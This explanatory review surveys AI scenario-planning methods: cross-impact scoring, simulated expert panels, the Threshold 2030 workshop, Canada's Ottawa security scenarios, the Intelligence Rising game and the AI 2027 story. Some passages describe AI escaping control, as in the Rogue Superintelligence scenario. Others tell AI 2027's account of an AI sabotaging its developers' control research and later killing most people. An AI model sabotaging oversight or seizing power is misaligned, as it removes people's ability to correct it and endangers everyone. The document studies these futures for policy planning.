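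Now suppose one expert argues that states won't sign a treaty unless AI is advancing alarmingly fast, and lowers the score for the effect of "not automated" on "agreement signed" from −1 to −2. In the calm world, signing and not signing now both total zero. The method allows ties, so the calm world is consistent with or without a treaty, and three scenarios survive. If the expert lowers the score to −3, the calm world is consistent only without a treaty. The arms race is consistent at all three scores.

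Changing one of the twelve scores by two points thus removes the set's only cooperative future. Weimer-Jehle measures this kind of fragility by the smallest gap in a scenario between a chosen outcome and its best rival. With the original scores, the gap is 4 for the arms race and 2 for the treaty world. Builders should publish these gaps along with the scores so that readers can see which scenarios depend on a disputed judgement.

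The method can also start from an inconsistent scenario and replace every badly supported outcome with the best-supported alternative, repeating this until nothing changes. If it starts from automated research, contained rivalry and no agreement, the first round switches the rivalry to escalating and adds a signed agreement. The second round removes the agreement, and the process stops at the arms race.

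Scoring all pairs of the Centre's nine factors in this way would take 144 numbers, if opposite outcomes mirror each other. A full yes-or-no check takes as many judgements (36 pairs of factors with four pairs of outcomes each), so the workload is no reason to avoid scores, although they are harder to agree on.

A consistent scenario is one whose parts support each other. Consistency doesn't make a scenario likely, and an inconsistent scenario can still occur because the real world can be out of balance while it changes. This matters for AI because a scenario for 2030 may describe the middle of a rapid change. Adding up the effects of individual outcomes can also miss effects that appear only when two outcomes occur together.

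### One language model as the whole panel

Scores like these normally come from expert workshops, which are slow and expensive. Ross and Ross (2026) replaced the experts with a language model in *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance*, which covers Germany's energy transition to 2050 rather than the future of AI.

A single model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview, played five experts on policy, technology, infrastructure, society and the international context. Ross and Ross told them to argue and not to agree too quickly, but to reach one decision on every item. The simulated panel chose 15 factors with three outcomes each, which allows 3¹⁵, or about 14 million, combinations. It then scored every influence from −3 to +3 and rated its confidence in each score from 1 to 5.

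Ross and Ross varied the scores at random, with more variation for scores they had less confidence in. The standard deviation was 0.2 for a score with the top confidence rating and 1.5 for one with the lowest. They ran the system 10,000 times in five-year steps, drawing new scores and adding random shocks. This addresses the weakness in the three-factor example, since a scenario that depends on one doubtful score will appear in some runs but not in others.

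The model then simulated ten stakeholders, including industry, trade unions and households, who compared four of the resulting pathways and chose one. Three more simulated experts turned that pathway into figures for energy models. Anyone can look up the reason given for a score in the transcripts, which run to more than 250,000 words.

The share of runs in line with net-zero emissions rose towards 2050, and the stakeholders chose a net-zero pathway with little hydrogen. They had been told to prefer pathways that reach net zero unless they could justify an exception, so their choice is hardly a finding. The storyline of the chosen pathway places the decisive shift in 2035, but the underlying emissions figures stay flat until 2040. Ross and Ross themselves warn that a consistent set of scores does not guarantee a coherent story. Their starting point for 2025, meant to describe Germany as it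 was, is not in balance, so real situations can also fail the test.

The larger gap is that Ross and Ross did not compare their panel with a human one. They say the method makes "high-quality" scenarios available to poorer regions at almost no cost, but they showed only that it runs. Five characters played by one model also do not provide five independent opinions. If the model misjudges how voters react to power lines, all five may share the mistake, and readers will not be able to detect it from their arguments. Ross and Ross mention that different models could play the experts, which would help a little.

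Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, tested simulated panels, mainly on cybersecurity. They hid one AI agent's success rate on a set of hacking tasks, showed a panel of five characters the other agents' rates, and asked it to estimate the missing one. Across three such benchmarks, the estimates of two leading models correlated with the true rates at 0.91 to 0.98 and missed them by 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points on average. When they concealed the names of the agents and benchmarks, the correlations fell to between −0.40 and 0.30, so the panels were using knowledge of the agents and benchmarks and not just patterns in the numbers. The panels were overconfident, since the ranges they called plausible contained the true value in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark.

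Lorenz and Fritz also used simulated panels to repeat three studies originally done with human experts, two on cybersecurity and one on rising sea levels. The simulated panels agreed with the humans on most quantities. One systematic difference came from an ambiguous question, and the estimates became consistent once Lorenz and Fritz clarified it. Making that correction with human experts would have meant reconvening the panel.

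These results support using a simulated panel to draft scores, find unclear questions and rerun an analysis cheaply. They give much weaker support for using it to decide which AI futures are consistent. A missing success rate has a true value that can be estimated well from similar agents, but nobody can look up how strongly an arms race hinders a treaty. The simulated and human panels also differed most on open-ended counts and on projections far into the future, and long-range scenarios consist largely of such projections.

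## Threshold 2030: economists work through three levels of AI capability

At Threshold 2030, a workshop in Boston on 30 and 31 October 2024, Convergence Analysis gave economists, AI policy experts and professional forecasters three ready-made descriptions of AI in 2030 and asked how each would affect the economy. This was a narrower job than deciding which AI futures are consistent. Metaculus, a website that collects and scores forecasts, co-hosted the workshop. *Conference Report* (Cheng, Bullock and colleagues, 2025) reports 30 participants, from organisations that included OpenAI, DeepMind, the UN, the OECD, MIT and Stanford. Convergence Analysis' *Convergence 2024 Impact Review* reports 25. According to the review, the workshop cost $77,000, which the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risk, covered.

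| Scenario | Organisers' title | What the AI of 2030 still cannot do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | "Current AI systems, but with improved capabilities" | Take the initiative or act independently; language models mostly wait for human direction |
| 2 | "Powerful, narrow AI systems that outperform humans on 95% of well-scoped tasks" | Beat people at combining tasks, handling many-sided responsibilities or communicating with other people; someone has to supervise it |
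| 3 | "Powerful, general AI systems that outperform humans on all forms of cognitive labor" | Nothing in cognitive work; AI can be a "drop-in" replacement in nearly all jobs |

Scenario 1 aged quickly. By June 2026 the British government was already describing AI systems that operated with high autonomy.

### Why Convergence fixed capability first

Suppose one economist expects 5% unemployment in 2030 and another expects 25%. They may disagree about how capable AI will be, or only about how soon dismissed workers will find new jobs. If both must assume the same AI capabilities, any remaining gap should reflect different views about economics.

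In its April 2024 research agenda, Convergence Analysis separates two questions about any assumption that distinguishes one scenario from another: what evidence there is for it, and what would follow if it were true. This lets people work on the consequences without first agreeing on the evidence, which is poor. Forecasters usually start from how often similar events have happened, but Convergence Analysis had pointed out that February that there are no earlier transitions to transformative AI to count. It cited a 2019 Metaculus tournament on AI progress in which the forecasts only narrowly beat chance, although an analysis of other AI questions found more favorable results.

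Scenarios can also show which forecasts are worth making. A ministry doesn't need to know which scenario is coming if a retraining grant helps in all three, but the probability of Scenario 3 matters if the grant helps in Scenario 1 and is useless in Scenario 3. The workshop broadly followed this order, with attendees describing the scenarios' effects before they chose the most important questions to forecast.

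### Describing the economy

On the first day, attendees wrote separately about the economy and society of each scenario, producing more than 100 pages. For Scenario 1, they described modest unemployment, lower wages in creative industries and otherwise slight changes in pay. For Scenario 3, their descriptions included unemployment as high as 40%, a universal basic income and the near-complete displacement of people from cognitive work. They expected prices to fall, first and most for digital and knowledge-intensive services. They also expected wealth to concentrate among owners of capital, technology companies and skilled professionals, and most thought the countries leading in AI would gain significant advantages over others. Cheng and colleagues give no separate result for Scenario 2 in their summary.

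The meaning of the 40% figure depends on which workers it covers. A blog commentary on the workshop, also titled *Threshold 2030*, quotes an attendee who predicted "40% unemployment in white-collar jobs", whereas Cheng and colleagues mention 40% unemployment without that restriction. If half of a country's workers were white-collar and everyone else had a job, 40% unemployment among white-collar workers would be 20% overall.

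Scenario 3 can be read as covering only cognitive labour or physical labour as well. Its title mentions only cognitive labour, but its description says AI replaces people in nearly all jobs, which would have to include plumbing and nursing. The description doesn't mention robots. Most attendees expected AI to assist skilled physical workers more than replace them, so they seem to have followed the title.

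### Mapping causes and effects

On the second day, attendees formed five groups and drew diagrams linking measurable quantities to an economic outcome. One chain ran from the median length of a clinical trial in 2030, through how governments regulate AI drug testing, to total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from given amounts of labour and capital. The groups then assumed Scenario 3 and estimated the values of such quantities in 2030.

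The group on diffusion, meaning the spread of AI through the economy, asked what share of cognitive work AI would automate by 2030. Its answer depended on access, regulation, implementation and cost, none of which Scenario 3 specifies. An AI that reviews contracts better than any lawyer but costs twice as much would fit the scenario but replace hardly any lawyers. Cheng's follow-up article, *A Taxonomy of Jobs Deeply Resistant to TAI Automation*, points out that AI that outperforms people at everything need not be cheaper than they are, and that it will not spread unless it is. Readers can easily assume a lower price that the scenarios don't specify. The blog commentary, for example, describes the AI of Scenario 2 as doing lawyers' and accountants' work "faster, cheaper", although the organisers had specified only better results.

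The inequality group used the Palma ratio, which divides the income share of the richest 10% by that of the poorest 40%. If those shares are 30% and 20%, the ratio is 1.5. In the group's transport example, self-driving cars would let a few owners of ride-hailing fleets collect income that had gone to drivers, while robots would create some maintenance work.

Another group argued that developing countries would supply energy and raw materials for AI as well as receive it. The group also expected richer countries to buy fewer goods and services from them. In India, the group's test case, AI might disrupt outsourcing, but the country's many technology workers could help other sectors adopt AI, at least where internet connections are good enough.

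The fifth group, on quality of life, found that losing work could harm people's mental health by taking away their sense of purpose, but that having more free time could improve it.

### Writing questions for forecasters

Attendees also proposed more than eighty forecasting questions and picked five as the most important to track. These concerned world unemployment, the share of world income that goes to labour, median daily income, whether AI can outperform professional forecasters, and the share of workers whom AI will "eventually" replace completely. Nobody could score the last question, because "eventually" has no end date. The unemployment question can be scored if it specifies a year, as Metaculus' *What will the total world unemployment rate be in 2030?* (2024) does. That question is due to resolve in January 2032, and its 24 forecasters put the rate at 6.44%.

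None of the five questions is about which scenario has arrived, and such a question would have been hard to write. To answer "Will AI outperform humans on 95% of well-scoped tasks by 2030?", for example, a judge would need a list of tasks, a way of counting them and a decision about which humans to compare with. Suppose an accounting office has 20 kinds of well-scoped task and AI is better at 19 of them, or 95%. If the remaining kind takes up half the hours the office spends on well-scoped tasks, AI is better for only 50% of those hours. If well-scoped tasks fill 40% of the working week, AI is better for 20% of all the office's work.

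The word "narrow" causes more trouble. Beating people at 95% of well-scoped tasks would take either a huge collection of narrow systems or one general system, which would not be narrow. Economists need to know which, because a small firm can adopt one general assistant far more easily than it can buy and connect dozens of specialised products.

### Forty per cent unemployment, or six

On the first day, Metaculus had also asked attendees for ten forecasts based on their own expectations rather than the scenarios. They forecast 6% more physicians by 2030, 9% fewer programmers, a stable labour share, a rise of $2.56 in median daily income and only a moderate rise in world unemployment. The blog commentary gives their median forecast for the unemployment rate as 6.39%.

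These numbers are consistent with the 40% in the written exercise, which was about a world that attendees had been told to imagine. But the forecasts cannot support the conclusion Cheng and colleagues draw from them, that AI would spread slowly before 2030 *even if* its capabilities advanced rapidly. An attendee might have answered 6% because they expected firms to adopt powerful AI slowly, or because they expected no such AI to exist by then.

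A median hides even more, because someone who sees a 30% chance of Scenario 3 with 40% unemployment, and otherwise expects about 6%, would still report a median not far above 6%.

Asking people to forecast the same quantity twice, once without conditions and once assuming the scenario has come true, can tell these beliefs apart. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, economists expected American growth, productivity and labour force participation to stay close to historical trends. They gave a scenario of exceptionally rapid AI progress a 14% chance, and predicted that it could bring much faster growth, more unequal wealth and far fewer people in the labour force. Doubt that AI will progress so rapidly therefore explains at least part of why these economists' main forecast stayed close to historical trends. The Boston groups made some estimates under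 Scenario 3, but these were for the measurements in their diagrams, such as the length of clinical trials, so they did not provide both kinds of forecast for unemployment.

### What the labour-share debate was about

The workshop's main debate was about the labour share in 2030. One side had to argue that it would rise and the other that it would fall. By the end, opinion had converged on the view that it would change little.

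Part of the argument was about economics. Those who expected a fall said that AI was starting to replace workers where it had previously made them more productive, and pointed to call centres, content creation and transport. Their opponents thought AI would raise the value of human skill. Economists who imagine the same AI can still disagree about this, so a capability scenario should not settle it in advance. The answer depends partly on how much more people buy when a service gets cheaper. In a follow-up article, Cheng guesses that a company's programming division might need 40% to 80% fewer people once AI does most of the work. If it needed 60% fewer, customers would have to buy two and a half times as much software to keep the same number of people employed.

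Other arguments came from gaps in the scenarios. The side predicting a rise said that big effects were unlikely by 2030 because new technology takes time to spread. That supports a prediction of little change rather than a rise, and its strength depends on when the AI arrives. The scenarios describe AI in 2030 but don't give an arrival date. If firms could buy Scenario 3 systems from 2027, they would have three years to reorganise, but if the systems came out in December 2029, hardly any firm could have changed by 2030. Two people might agree completely about how firms behave and still give different answers because they assumed different arrival dates.

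Some attendees said that the "true labor share" could rise as goods became cheaper, but this is a claim about what wages can buy, not about the share of income that goes to workers. If workers receive 52% of total income, and that income grows by 10% while their pay stays the same, their share falls to about 47%, even if lower prices let them buy more than before.

Those who agreed on a stable labor share may also have been quite unsure about it. Metaculus' *Global Labor Share of GDP in 2030* (2024), a public question from the workshop's series, has a median forecast of 52%. Its 25 forecasters together gave a one-in-four chance that the share would be below 46.7% and the same chance that it would be above 57.7%.

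### Can capability be held fixed?

Fixing the level of AI capability assumes that the rest of the economy can vary freely around it, which is only partly true. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* examines how much economic value AI would have to promise to justify the investment needed for further growth in computing power. If firms buy little AI, investors may stop paying for the training runs that would produce Scenario 3 systems. Such systems could still exist with almost no adoption, since investors can pay for years in the hope of later revenue. But an economist who describes that world should explain where the funding came from.

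Convergence had itself warned that analysts who study one uncertainty at a time miss the effects of combinations, but it then built the workshop around a single uncertainty. A modest fix would be to write four versions of Scenario 3, with AI that is either cheap or expensive and arrives in either 2027 or 2029. Each group of economists could take one version, and the groups could then compare their numbers.

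*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) uses a formal model instead of discussion. The model calculates growth, wages, labour share and unemployment for three paths of AI capability up to 2030, and assumes that displaced workers have to look for jobs in other occupations. On the modest path, AI adds less than half a percentage point to growth by 2030 and about a tenth of a percentage point to unemployment. Such a model makes the economic assumptions explicit, so a critic can dispute how quickly workers find new jobs without also disputing how AI will develop. But like the workshop, it takes the path of AI capability as given.

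Some participants may also have described a milder scenario than the one they were given. The organisers told attendees to set aside their own views about AI progress, but an economist who finds Scenario 3 absurd may soften it without noticing. The organisers could have got some idea of how often this happened by asking each attendee how likely the scenario was and checking whether the sceptics predicted smaller effects.

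### What came of it

Cheng and colleagues concluded that existing statistics track AI's economic effects poorly and that very few concrete policy proposals dealt with those effects. They also wanted research groups to work towards agreement on what governments should do. After the workshop, Convergence started a project called the AGI Social Contract. Cheng now leads it and is also research director of the Windfall Trust, a non-profit that wants everyone to share in the gains from AI. The project's opening essay, *Forging a New AGI Social Contract*, announced a series of policy proposals on subjects such as international taxation, liability for AI and alternatives to a basic income.

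Metaculus later ran a tournament with 93 questions about work, such as how the number of American software developers will change by 2030 and 2035. Metaculus' *Introducing the Labor Automation Forecasting Hub* adds conditional questions, which the Boston forecasts lacked, about what would happen without further AI progress or with strong economic growth. The first condition helps isolate the effect of AI, but strong growth is itself an economic outcome and could have other causes.

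In July 2026 the Windfall Trust and the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that had sent people to Threshold 2030 in Boston, brought union leaders, companies and civil society groups together in Washington. According to Partnership on AI's *Steering AI's Economic Impacts Before They Arrive* (2026), participants were to imagine two versions of 2030, based partly on the OECD's scenarios, and work back to what they should start doing in 2026. Partnership on AI's *Planning for More Than One Future* describes a "Slow" version, in which people get fewer hours than they want or their earnings fluctuate, and a "Fast" version, in which jobs disappear faster than new ones appear. Because both versions already included the economic effects that Threshold 2030 had asked its economists to work out, unions and employers could discuss policy straight away, but they could not use the exercise to find out whether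 rapid AI progress would destroy jobs faster than it created them.

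## Exercises with officials: the Ottawa workshop and the Intelligence Rising game

On 26 March 2025, about thirty security and intelligence officials, AI researchers and industry representatives spent a day in Ottawa discussing AI scenarios that other people had written. The economists in Boston had worked in the same way, but the subject in Ottawa was national security. In Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game that began with researchers in Oxford and Cambridge, participants play presidents, defence ministers and chief executives, and create the scenario through their decisions.

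### Thirty combinations, five scenarios

The Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, hosted the Ottawa workshop with the Privy Council Office, the department that supports Canada's prime minister and cabinet. Cass-Beggs and da Mota built the scenario set in *AI National Security Scenarios* from three uncertainties: how capable AI is in 2030, on five levels from a stall to superintelligence; whether people can reliably control the systems; and whether the frontier has many developers, a few, or only one. That gives 5 × 2 × 3 = 30 combinations.

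The British and Brussels teams had shortened their lists mainly by removing contradictory combinations. Cass-Beggs and da Mota instead picked the combinations that raised new and important problems for national security, and they preferred extreme ones because governments tend to neglect them.

| Scenario | AI in 2030 | Who has the best systems | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Stall | Slightly better than in 2026 and more reliable | Many companies in many countries | Misuse by criminals, terrorists and hostile states |
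| Precarious Precipice | Better than people at many computer tasks, but short of AGI | Many companies and states, with very unequal access | Failures in critical systems; people gradually lose their say in decisions |
| Hypercompetition | Superintelligent and controllable | Two or more rival companies or states | War between the rivals |
| Hyperpower | Superintelligent and controllable | One company or state | Lasting global tyranny |
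| Rogue Superintelligence | Superintelligent and beyond control | Nobody | Human extinction or permanent loss of power |

They published their reasons, so readers can dispute them. For example, they left out worlds where AI merely matches people in 2030, reasoning that the owner of such a system could run many fast copies and would soon have superintelligence. If that step took ten years, the set would have no scenario for the years in between, when the situation would be roughly that of the OECD's *Progress Accelerates*. They also paired the weaker systems only with good control, so the set has little for an official worried about moderately capable agents that often disobey.

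Cass-Beggs and da Mota think it highly unlikely that anyone could control a superintelligence by 2030, but they wrote two scenarios in which people do, because some companies and policymakers are counting on that control. Wack's "three-miracles" scenario had a similar purpose at Shell. In Ottawa, the two scenarios let officials ask what could go wrong even if the hardest technical problem were solved.

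Parts of the set soon became outdated. In *Precarious Precipice*, AI agents in 2030 complete coding and engineering tasks that take an expert several hours or days, but the best models had already reached that level in software by November 2026.

### What the groups in Ottawa found

The participants received a background paper in advance and worked in groups, two of which had facilitators from Policy Horizons Canada, the government's foresight unit. The groups explored the risks in a scenario and proposed policies for Canada and for international bodies. The organisers divided *Hypercompetition* into a version with rival companies and one with rival states, and *Hyperpower* into an American and a Chinese version, for seven discussions in all. In a closing plenary, the participants looked for common themes.

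The *AI Stall* group concluded that the spread of existing AI would transform national security even if the technology hardly improved. They feared that institutional inertia would cause security services to miss important changes, and that lone attackers would have better tools just as job losses were causing unrest. In *Precarious Precipice*, participants worried that people would forget how to do work they had automated, including work that keeps infrastructure running.

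The two *Hyperpower* discussions are the most interesting to compare because the AI is equally powerful in both and only the country differs. The group with the American version debated whether superintelligence might solve the world's problems. It named nuclear war as the main risk, since a rival might strike before the gap in power grew too large. The group with the Chinese version identified no benefits, and some members called it "the worst thing that could possibly happen". Several participants justified the difference by calling the United States an ally of Canada. When someone asked what would happen if American politics changed that, some suggested hoping to be on the Americans' good side.

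The discussion exposed an assumption that a written plan could easily hide: that Canada's safety in an American *Hyperpower* depends on American goodwill. It is weaker evidence about how officials in general see the two countries, because there was only one conversation about each version and the contrast may partly reflect who took part.

The *Rogue Superintelligence* group considered destroying the world's electronics with electromagnetic pulses to stop the AI, but recognised that this would cause mass starvation and wipe out much medical and scientific knowledge. Members therefore proposed stockpiles, paper records and training for citizens, though they emphasised international agreements to prevent such an AI from being built most. One member said the preparations would also be useful in other disasters, just as wheelchair ramps also help people with prams.

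### Policies that recurred, and policies that collide

Participants in six of the seven discussions recommended some kind of international cooperation. Recommendations from three discussions included ways to verify that others keep their promises, and the same number included archives that could survive a digital collapse. Two groups asked for AI incident reporting systems, one modelled on aviation safety, and the plenary supported the idea, with protection for whistleblowers.

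However, the same phrase can refer to different policies. Cooperation meant an alliance to put pressure on China in the Chinese *Hyperpower* discussion, but in the *Rogue Superintelligence* discussion it meant agreements that would do little good unless China joined them. A government that built the alliance first might find it harder to negotiate the agreements.

Cass-Beggs and da Mota divide their policy options into "no regrets" actions, which would help in most or all scenarios, and "necessary bets", which one particular scenario calls for. The eleven "no regrets" actions include the following:

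- spreading reliable AI tools while keeping unreliable ones out of critical systems
- retraining and income support for displaced workers
- limits on AI in key military decisions
- shared monitoring of AI incidents and plans for a joint emergency response
- stronger defences against cyberattacks and engineered diseases.

Planners usually carry out the first kind and only prepare the second. Cass-Beggs and da Mota argue that AI might advance too suddenly for that, so governments may have to implement both as soon as possible. But some of the bets conflict. The *AI Stall* bet promotes rapid adoption by removing regulatory obstacles, while *Precarious Precipice* may require international limits on how much of society AI runs. A government can negotiate these limits in advance without applying them, but once it applies them it can no longer maximise adoption.

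Competition policy has the same difficulty. Antitrust measures guard against *Hyperpower* by stopping one company from controlling everything. If they succeed and several companies reach superintelligence together, the result is *Hypercompetition*, with its risk of war. One participant observed that the riskiest scenarios had superintelligence in the fewest hands, but the *AI Stall* group had worried about powerful tools in too many hands. Comparing the scenarios makes these conflicts clear, but settling them requires some view of which danger is greater or more likely.

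### A finding that was also a premise

Cass-Beggs and da Mota report the workshop's overarching finding that governments need to prepare for every kind of AI future, including AGI or superintelligence within five years. But five of the seven discussions began by assuming superintelligence in 2030. Participants could work out what governments would need in that scenario, but the exercise did not test whether it is plausible enough to plan for.

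Their better argument, which doesn't depend on the workshop, is that even a 5% chance of AGI or superintelligence in the next five years would make it irresponsible to have no plan, given what is at stake. They call the costs of acting now "relatively modest" but don't estimate them, so a critic can ask what the plan would cost or dispute the 5%.

The distinction matters because others now cite the exercise as evidence. The Network for Strategic Analysis (2026), a Canadian group of security researchers, wrote that the exercise had "concluded" that governments must prepare now for human-level or superhuman systems within five years, which sounds like a judgement by Canada's security officials. Cass-Beggs and da Mota are more careful and note that their text does not necessarily reflect the views of all participants or their organisations. But like the OECD team reporting its interviews, they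 attribute opinions to "some" or "several" people without saying how many.

### How Intelligence Rising works

The game is a tabletop exercise, in which participants play governments, companies or other actors as a situation unfolds. Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox (2019) describe its early forms in *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play*. At first, players chose their own roles and could attempt anything. A game lasted four to eight turns, each covering one or two years. Players negotiated and acted in public and in private, and the facilitator then told them how the world had changed.

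The designers wanted players to choose realistic actions without being too cautious. As a rule of thumb, one action in ten should be one that the player thinks the real actor has only a 10% chance of taking. One game, in which three players led the United States, China and the European Union, ended in 2035 with 17.1% unemployment, a basic income that kept most people content, and an AGI whose safety was disputed.

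Free play covered many futures, but the designers found it hard to see patterns in them. So in 2019 they added rules and fixed roles. Eight players took the parts of the American and Chinese presidents, their defence chiefs, and the chief executives and heads of AI research at Alphabet and Tencent.

*Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) describes the structured game. The game has four teams, two for states and two for technology companies. Each turn, every team chooses two policy actions of any kind and decides how to use its AI researchers. The teams commit to their choices without knowing what the others have chosen, and the facilitator then works out all the results together. The limit of two actions forces teams to set priorities. For example, a government that uses both on a trade dispute has none left that turn for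 a safety agreement.

Research follows a "technology tree", a chart of AI technologies in which teams must develop the earlier ones before starting on the later ones. In the 2019 rules, each organisation had a limited amount of "talent", which it could put into research that moved it along the tree or into products based on what it had already discovered. It could do either openly or in secret. The team rolled one die for each unit of talent on a project, and players could try to lure talent away from one another.

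The facilitator also tracks each team's budget and its soft, hard and cyber power, which affect whether its actions succeed. The 2019 version also measured "world chaos", the instability that AI causes or distracts governments from dealing with.

After the last turn, the facilitator reveals what was secret. Players judge how well they served their roles' goals, discuss what surprised them and record any rulings they disagree with.

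### Forty-three games, three memories

Gruetzemacher and colleagues studied 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024, which totalled almost 200 hours, or about four and a half hours per game. In *Intelligence Rising*, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge, where Avin works, presents the game as training for present and future decision-makers. Gruetzemacher and colleagues also call it primarily a teaching tool, although they think its open-ended actions make it useful for exploring plausible futures too.

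The games repeatedly turned into races. According to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025), the game's developers found that companies stressed safety to governments but often gave it low priority internally. Governments that believed they were falling behind sometimes used military force to stop the leader from deploying transformative AI. Players also made international agreements but struggled to keep them robust. Cybersecurity was critical, and unexpected crises could change the course of a game.

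In almost all of the early games, players kept pursuing more advanced AI with every resource they could spare, even after previous advances had proved destabilising. Cooperation on safety was often necessary for everyone to do well. It was easier to achieve when it started early, or when an accident or a dangerous project gave the players a common threat.

These observations come from the people who ran the games. A specialist in drawing out expert judgement questioned the three senior facilitators, who had helped design the game, ruled on what happened in it and then written up the lessons. A skilled questioner can make people explain their reasoning and consider other explanations, but can't recover what they overlooked at the time. Dramatic games are also easier to remember than dull ones. If somebody who had not run the games had coded a log of every action, readers could learn how many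 of the 43 games included a military strike, and whether strikes became more common in later years or the facilitators only became more worried about them.

### What the rules decide

Even exact counts would describe the game, not the world. Suppose a team rolls three dice for each research project and needs at least one six. Its chance of success each turn is 1 − (5/6)³, or 42%. If superintelligence is four such projects away, the team will reach it within eight turns in 46% of games. If a five also counts as a success, the chance per turn rises to 70% and the team gets there in 94% of games, even if the players behave identically.

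The rules also shape behaviour. Intelligence Rising puts teams in conditions that resemble a race, so racing is unsurprising. In the 2019 version, players could put talent only into research or products, which encouraged them to keep building. Knowing how often teams gave up an advantage the rules offered, and why, would be more informative than knowing that they raced.

The designers answer several of these objections. Avin and colleagues respond to the concern about the facilitator's influence by saying that they kept up with research on AI and AI strategy, and that players can challenge rulings in the debrief. This helps, but the debrief comes after the game, when a ruling has already affected everything that followed it. Larger wargames sometimes use a "white cell", one or more people whose explicit role is to judge the results. Such wargames can take a year to prepare, which is hard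 to justify for a half-day class.

Avin and colleagues concede that the game assumes fairly rapid progress, about which experts disagree. They defend the choice by arguing that role-play is most useful for large and uncertain changes, that a fast game is more engaging, and that decision-makers will need to prepare if such changes are only decades away. They also tell players about the assumption at every debrief. These are good reasons to play a fast game, but they aren't evidence that AI will advance that quickly.

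The designers also accept that the game shows AI from the viewpoint of powerful people. Nurses, voters and small countries appear mainly in events that affect presidents and chief executives. The designers chose this viewpoint to study strategic decisions, and say that other games have successfully put players in less powerful positions.

They had also hoped to make less dramatic versions, and some later work has been less dramatic. SXSW London's *Decision-Making at the Edge* (2026) announced a session on Science 2030, a role-play about the next five years of AI in science. Its presenters came from Google DeepMind, a British government research agency and Technology Strategy Roleplay, the charity behind Intelligence Rising.

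### When to talk and when to play

Avin and colleagues, drawing on earlier writers, say role-play suits situations where the outcome depends on how several actors respond to one another, the actors' options are unclear, and many complex organisations may have to work together. It also helps if large changes are likely and the actors are in conflict.

*Hypercompetition* meets all of these conditions, but *AI Stall* meets them much less well because its outcome depends on how thousands of firms and offices adopt AI, and four teams cannot represent them. For that scenario, a ministry would probably learn more from a discussion among people who know hospitals, banks and police forces.

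Discussion is a weak test of proposals that involve rivals, because the participants don't have to act on them. The Ottawa group on rival states recommended that those states share information to prevent dangerous escalation. In a game, the American team would have to decide what to reveal to a Chinese team that might use the information to catch up. If the American team refused, the players would have found a problem with the recommendation that the Ottawa group did not have to address.

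A game can be useful even if it produces such a reaction only once. Players of Intelligence Rising sometimes invent organisations in the middle of a game. If a player did this to get round a treaty on large AI projects, the ministry that drafted the treaty would want to know. Officials could then ask whether a real government or company could do the same. But they should not use the number of players who tried it to estimate how likely it is, because players risk nothing, often know little about the job of a technology executive, and may act boldly because the designers asked for some unlikely moves.

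Avin and colleagues cite research in which people who acted out a conflict predicted the real decisions much better than people who only imagined themselves in the parties' place. This is a reason to role-play an opponent rather than guess what they will do, but it doesn't show that a game can predict ten years of AI development, where each early mistake changes every later turn.

Some exercises combine the two methods. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a RAND exercise in which participants play a committee of the most senior US security officials and have to recommend a response to a written AI crisis, the "Robot Insurgency". RAND ran the exercise four times, starting from the same crisis each time. Repetition helps to separate reactions that the situation provokes from those that depend on one forceful person, although four runs are too few to say how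 often either occurs. The scenario *AI 2027* also used tabletop exercises.

*Red Kraken*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, describes an exercise in which members of two US House committees played the US government during a crisis over Taiwan in 2027. An AI agent trained on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations played the Chinese government. The politicians brought political experience and habits that students playing a president lack. Because the agent had learned from China's past conduct, the exercise was better suited to testing US reactions than to discovering what China might do for the first time.

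## AI 2027: one detailed path, tested in exercises and scored against events

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) tells one dated story in detail, whereas the sets described so far each cover several broad futures. The story runs from mid-2025 to about 2030 and follows 2027, the decisive year, month by month. Its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, worked on scenario planning at OpenAI before founding the AI Futures Project, the non-profit that published the story on 3 April 2025.

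In the story, a fictional American company called OpenBrain trains AI agents that become better and better at programming. China steals OpenBrain's best model in early 2027, around the time AI takes over nearly all of the company's coding. Better AI speeds up AI research, which produces still better AI, and superintelligence follows within about a year. Researchers notice that the AI seems to be sabotaging their work on controlling it. Someone leaks a memo about the warning signs to the *New York Times*, and a committee of officials and executives votes on whether to slow down.

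If the committee races on, AI ends up running the American and Chinese economies, and in 2030 it kills almost everyone with a biological weapon. If the committee slows down, OpenBrain switches to a safer design and has only a few months to test it. The design works, though very few people may still end up holding power.

### Drafts, reviewers and a second ending

Eli Lifland, who co-wrote AI 2027, described the work in *50* (Filan, 2026), an episode of a podcast on AI safety. He wrote most of the first draft in early 2024. Thomas Larsen joined around the middle of that year, and Romeo Dean forecast computing power and security. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, rewrote several drafts to make them more engaging.

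According to *AI 2027*, the team wrote the period up to mid-2025, then each following period until they reached an ending. They then scrapped the result and repeated the process. The writers say they were not aiming for any particular ending. After finishing the race ending, they later added a more hopeful branch that starts from roughly the same premises.

More than 100 people gave feedback, including dozens of experts on AI governance and dozens on the technology. AI Futures Project's *About Us* thanks Yoshua Bengio, the AI critic Gary Marcus and the economist Anton Korinek, among others. It also thanks Daan Juijn, who co-wrote the Centre for Future Generations set, so the two projects' similar take-off stories are not independent.

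Lifland told Filan that the authors added the second ending, the slowdown, mainly because they wanted to show what success would require and worried that a single ending would make them look more confident than they were. *Thoughts on AI 2027*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), finds only the race ending realistic and calls the other an exercise in hope. The AI 2027 authors partly agree. They consider the race more likely, and Lifland says that people in the slowdown ending barely get by. The team's next scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A* (July 2026), is partly a recommendation, in which the American government acts as the authors hope it would.

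### Games that start in April 2027

AI 2027 draws on about 25 tabletop exercises, and the AI Futures Project has now run its game more than 30 times. Each game lasts four hours and has 8 to 14 players. Players have included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, as well as congressional staff and journalists.

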